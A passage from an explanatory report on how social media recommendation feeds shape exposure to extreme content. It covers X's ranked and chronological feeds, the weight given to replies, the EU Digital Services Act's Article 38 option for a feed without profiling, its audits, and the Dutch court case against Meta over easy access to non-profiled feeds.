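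One reason may be that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. Of the users who moved to it, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of only about ten people. However, the accounts that the users who moved followed would also have increased the share of conservative posts in their chronological feeds by an estimated 9 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 15.

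A chronological feed can therefore preserve the effects of earlier recommendations. If X introduces someone to an extremist account and they follow it, switching off the ranking will leave the account in their feed. Gauthier and colleagues did not test this for extremist accounts. They also caution that people who had already chosen the chronological feed may respond to a switch differently from other users.

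### Replies to posts that people dislike

Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in X's personalised For You feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The finding comes from *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in PNAS in August 2026, for which Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They surveyed each person on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and scored the posts in both feeds on the same values.

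The researchers think replies are largely responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to things that angered them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed. Bekavac and Mayer mention an earlier analysis of X's 2023 release, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, a post with a 2 percent chance of a reply and no chance of a like would score 0.54 (0.02 × 27), while a post with a 30 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply would score 0.30.

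The pattern was stronger among Democrats, possibly because X had more right-wing posts for them to argue with. The study was observational, and it measured conflict with a user's values rather than extremism. Still, the same mechanism could increase exposure to extreme content, since a system that treats replies as a sign of interest may show more neo-Nazi posts to someone who often argues with neo-Nazis.

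Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had contributed most to such "ragebait". He said that in July 2026 X began giving predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X has not published data to support that figure. All the studies above collected their data before the change, so they may overstate how much provocative content For You now contains.

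The closest thing to a test of extremism on X is an experiment that Twitter ran with academics, published by Huszár and colleagues in 2022. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, it involved about two million users and found that the ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. It found no evidence that the ranking amplified extreme groups. The experiment predates Musk's purchase of the company, and it again compared the ranked feed with a chronological one.

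### What Article 38 requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets extra rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires them to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their interests or behaviour.

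Legal scholars writing in *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) interpret this, "roughly speaking", as a duty to offer a version that is not personalised. However, the law's boundary falls in a slightly different place. A chronological feed uses a personal list of followed accounts but predicts nothing about the user, and CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* gives it as an example of a feed without profiling. Platforms can therefore comply with quite different feeds:

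- TikTok announced an opt-in version of its For You page in August 2023. As Tubefilter (2023) reported, it replaces personal recommendations with more general ones, including popular videos.
- Meta offers chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram.
- X has the Following feed, which already existed before the rule took effect.
- YouTube users can switch off and clear their history, which empties the homepage but leaves the suggestions beside each video.

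These options give users little control over personalisation beyond turning it on or off. ISD's *Towards transparent recommender systems* notes that TikTok users can filter out hashtags and keywords but cannot choose which data or preferences shape their recommendations.

The law also requires yearly independent audits, but these provide little information about what the alternative feeds contain. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors said they had compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but did not report how much they differed. Meta's auditors checked that the option existed and that users could easily reach it. TikTok's auditors said they lacked the evidence to tell whether the settings had worked properly throughout the audit period. Solarova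 and colleagues conclude that such audits can confirm that a non-profiled mode exists, but not that users in that mode are no longer profiled.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The option of a feed without personal ranking has little effect if users cannot find it or keep it switched on. Instagram put its chronological feed behind the logo at the top of the app, and Facebook put its own in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. Both apps also returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta over this in September 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election.

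On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court held that someone who moves between sections of an app has not chosen to return to a profiled feed, and that having to choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to put the option of a non-profiled feed where Dutch users could easily find it, and to keep that feed on until they changed it.

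Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, and an appeal court extended the deadline to the end of December, which was after the election. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4 percent of users did not have them until at least mid-March. The appeal court upheld the ruling in March and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only the Netherlands, and as of July 2026 the European Commission had not issued guidance on how platforms elsewhere should design the option.

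The case was about users' freedom to choose how they receive information. The court did not need to decide whether a feed without profiling contains less extreme content.

### A missing audit

No published audit appears to have measured extreme content in the feeds that platforms offer under Article 38. The closest evidence comes from other non-personalised settings. On YouTube, for example, the hidden viewers received more extreme recommendations than the identified viewers.

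Another example is Rumble, a video site whose "Editor's Picks" are open to visitors without an account. The Jerusalem Post reports that analysts collected 4,412 of these videos over six months and reviewed 259 that a keyword search had flagged as possibly relevant to antisemitism. They found slurs, Holocaust distortion and conspiracy theories about Jewish control. The report does not give the share of picks that were antisemitic, and the name suggests that staff choose them, so the findings are weak evidence about popularity rankings, but they do show that a feed can expose people to extreme content without profiling them.

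An audit of the Article 38 feeds would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could train a group of accounts on extreme channels, switch half of them to the non-profiled option, and also run untrained accounts with that option. On TikTok, the trained and untrained accounts using the option should receive similar feeds. A clear difference would mean that the option still uses their history. If the feeds were similar, the amount of extreme content in them would show how much TikTok recommends without personal data.

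### What the law can achieve

The benefit of Article 38 depends on which feed replaces the profiled one. In the invented two-by-two table, a user's history raised the share of extreme suggestions beside an extreme video from 8 to 14 percent. An item-based feed, which doesn't use that history, would return the share to 8 percent. A feed of popular videos wouldn't use the video on screen either, so everyone in a country might see the same share of extreme videos, which could be 1 percent or 10 percent.

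In a chronological feed, the share of extremist posts depends on whom people follow and how often those accounts post. If someone follows 100 accounts, and five are extremist accounts that post ten times a day while the rest post once, extremists supply 50 of the 145 daily posts, or 34 percent. A ranked feed might have shown this person fewer extremist posts.

If viewing history is the main cause of exposure, a popularity-based or item-based feed addresses that cause, but only for people who select it. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 24 percent were using the chronological feed before the experiment. People who enjoy extreme videos have little reason to leave a feed that recommends them. The option is more useful to people who see unwanted material because they once clicked out of curiosity or replied in anger, provided the setting stays on, as the Dutch court required.

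If exposure to extreme content comes mainly from links or popularity learned from everyone's behaviour, removing a user's profile will do little to reduce it. For people with harmless interests, removal could even increase exposure, as hiding may have done for the viewers on YouTube.

Articles 34 and 35 are more relevant in that case. They require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including those from recommender design. As the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains, these risks can come from how a platform works as well as from individual posts. A platform could demote certain content for everyone, as YouTube did with borderline videos, or give less weight to angry replies. Such changes would also affect people who never open the settings.

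In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views up or down in people's X feeds for a week. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party. The researchers first had to define which posts counted as hostile or antidemocratic. A regulator or platform that wanted to demote extreme content would have to make a similar judgement about legal speech. Article 38 avoids that judgement by leaving the choice of feed to the user.
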